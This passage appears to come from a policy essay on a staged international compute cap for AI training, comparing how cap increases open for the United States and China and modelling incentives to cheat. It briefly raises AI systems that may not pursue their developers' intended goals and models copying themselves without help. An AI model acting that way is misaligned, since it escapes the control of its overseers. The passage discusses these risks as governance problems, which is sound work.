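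If a smaller country left, it would do less damage. It would still have to build a data centre, and Finke reports that the fastest planned gigawatt-scale one would take a year. The remaining parties would have some months to cut off its supply of chips, and the cap could continue without it.

### Opening a step for everyone or party by party

In the example, each step opens for all parties at the same time, once the United States and China have both passed. The table compares this rule with two others, assuming that American developers satisfy the panel in month 12 and Chinese developers in month 24.

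| Rule | What happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Opens for all when both have passed | Both start larger runs in month 24 | The slower country can delay its rival |
| Opens for all when one has passed | Both start in month 12 | Chinese developers train larger models before anyone has certified their methods |
| Opens for each country as it passes | The United States starts a year before China | The early pass creates a lead |

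Separate opening could give the United States a large lead. If algorithms improve threefold a year, Chinese developers working under the old cap would need about 25 months to make up for a tenfold difference in compute, more than three times the seven-month lead that Finke assumes the United States has today. The actual gap would be smaller because some American methods would reach China through publications and staff who change employers, but Beijing could hardly ignore it.

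In Gan's model, even a modest advantage for one country can undermine a pause. If the two countries have equal prospects in a race, both prefer cooperation until month 18.9. If the leader would win 55% of the strategic control at stake, both prefer it only until month 10.8, and at 60% only until month 2.9, because the follower gains less from cooperating and is more tempted to cheat. Gan does not model lifting the cap for one country before the other, but an early licence would probably shift a race in the same direction.

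Separate opening rewards safety work, because a country that solved the problem first would benefit at once and no rival could hold it back. Joint opening weakens that incentive, though it gives the leading country a reason to help the slower one pass.

Another option is to certify methods instead of countries. The draft treaty includes a list of approved training techniques. If the panel found a method of training and securing a model safe at 10^25 FLOP, any party could use it at that scale under inspection. No country would gain a legal head start, and a slower country could not block the step. But the developer that invented the method would have to share it, and a description detailed enough to copy safely might also help others train more capable models. That risk looks acceptable for step 1, where the finding rests mostly on misuse tests and the security of the data centre, but by step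 3 the method itself might be the dangerous part.

### Choices the example leaves open

The largest gap is the safety finding for step 3, which concerns whether models pursue the goals their developers intended. Researchers have no accepted test for that. The drafters could leave the step out until a test exists, which would be more honest, but governments could not then see how the agreement would end. They could also include the step with a loosely worded condition and leave the panel to interpret it under pressure from two governments.

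The size of the steps is also arbitrary. Six increases of about 3.2 times would reach the same cap as three tenfold increases, and each mistaken increase would allow less additional compute. But better algorithms provide a gain of about that size in a year, so the panel might struggle to tell the effect of its decision from ordinary progress. It would also have to make twice as many decisions.

Starting the cap at 10^24 FLOP gives the most protection but requires the largest concessions from the countries whose developers are furthest ahead. A starting cap at the size of today's largest runs would be easier to agree on, but it could rise only slightly before it allowed models that nobody has experience with, so the panel would have to make its hardest judgement first.

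Finke raises the possibility of replacing the compute cap with limits on what AI systems can do, such as copying themselves without help or carrying out cyberattacks at a given level. If these limits described the danger accurately, they would need no schedule for lifting them. But nobody can currently define those abilities in a way that a determined developer could not get around, and inspectors would discover that a model had crossed a limit only after it was trained.
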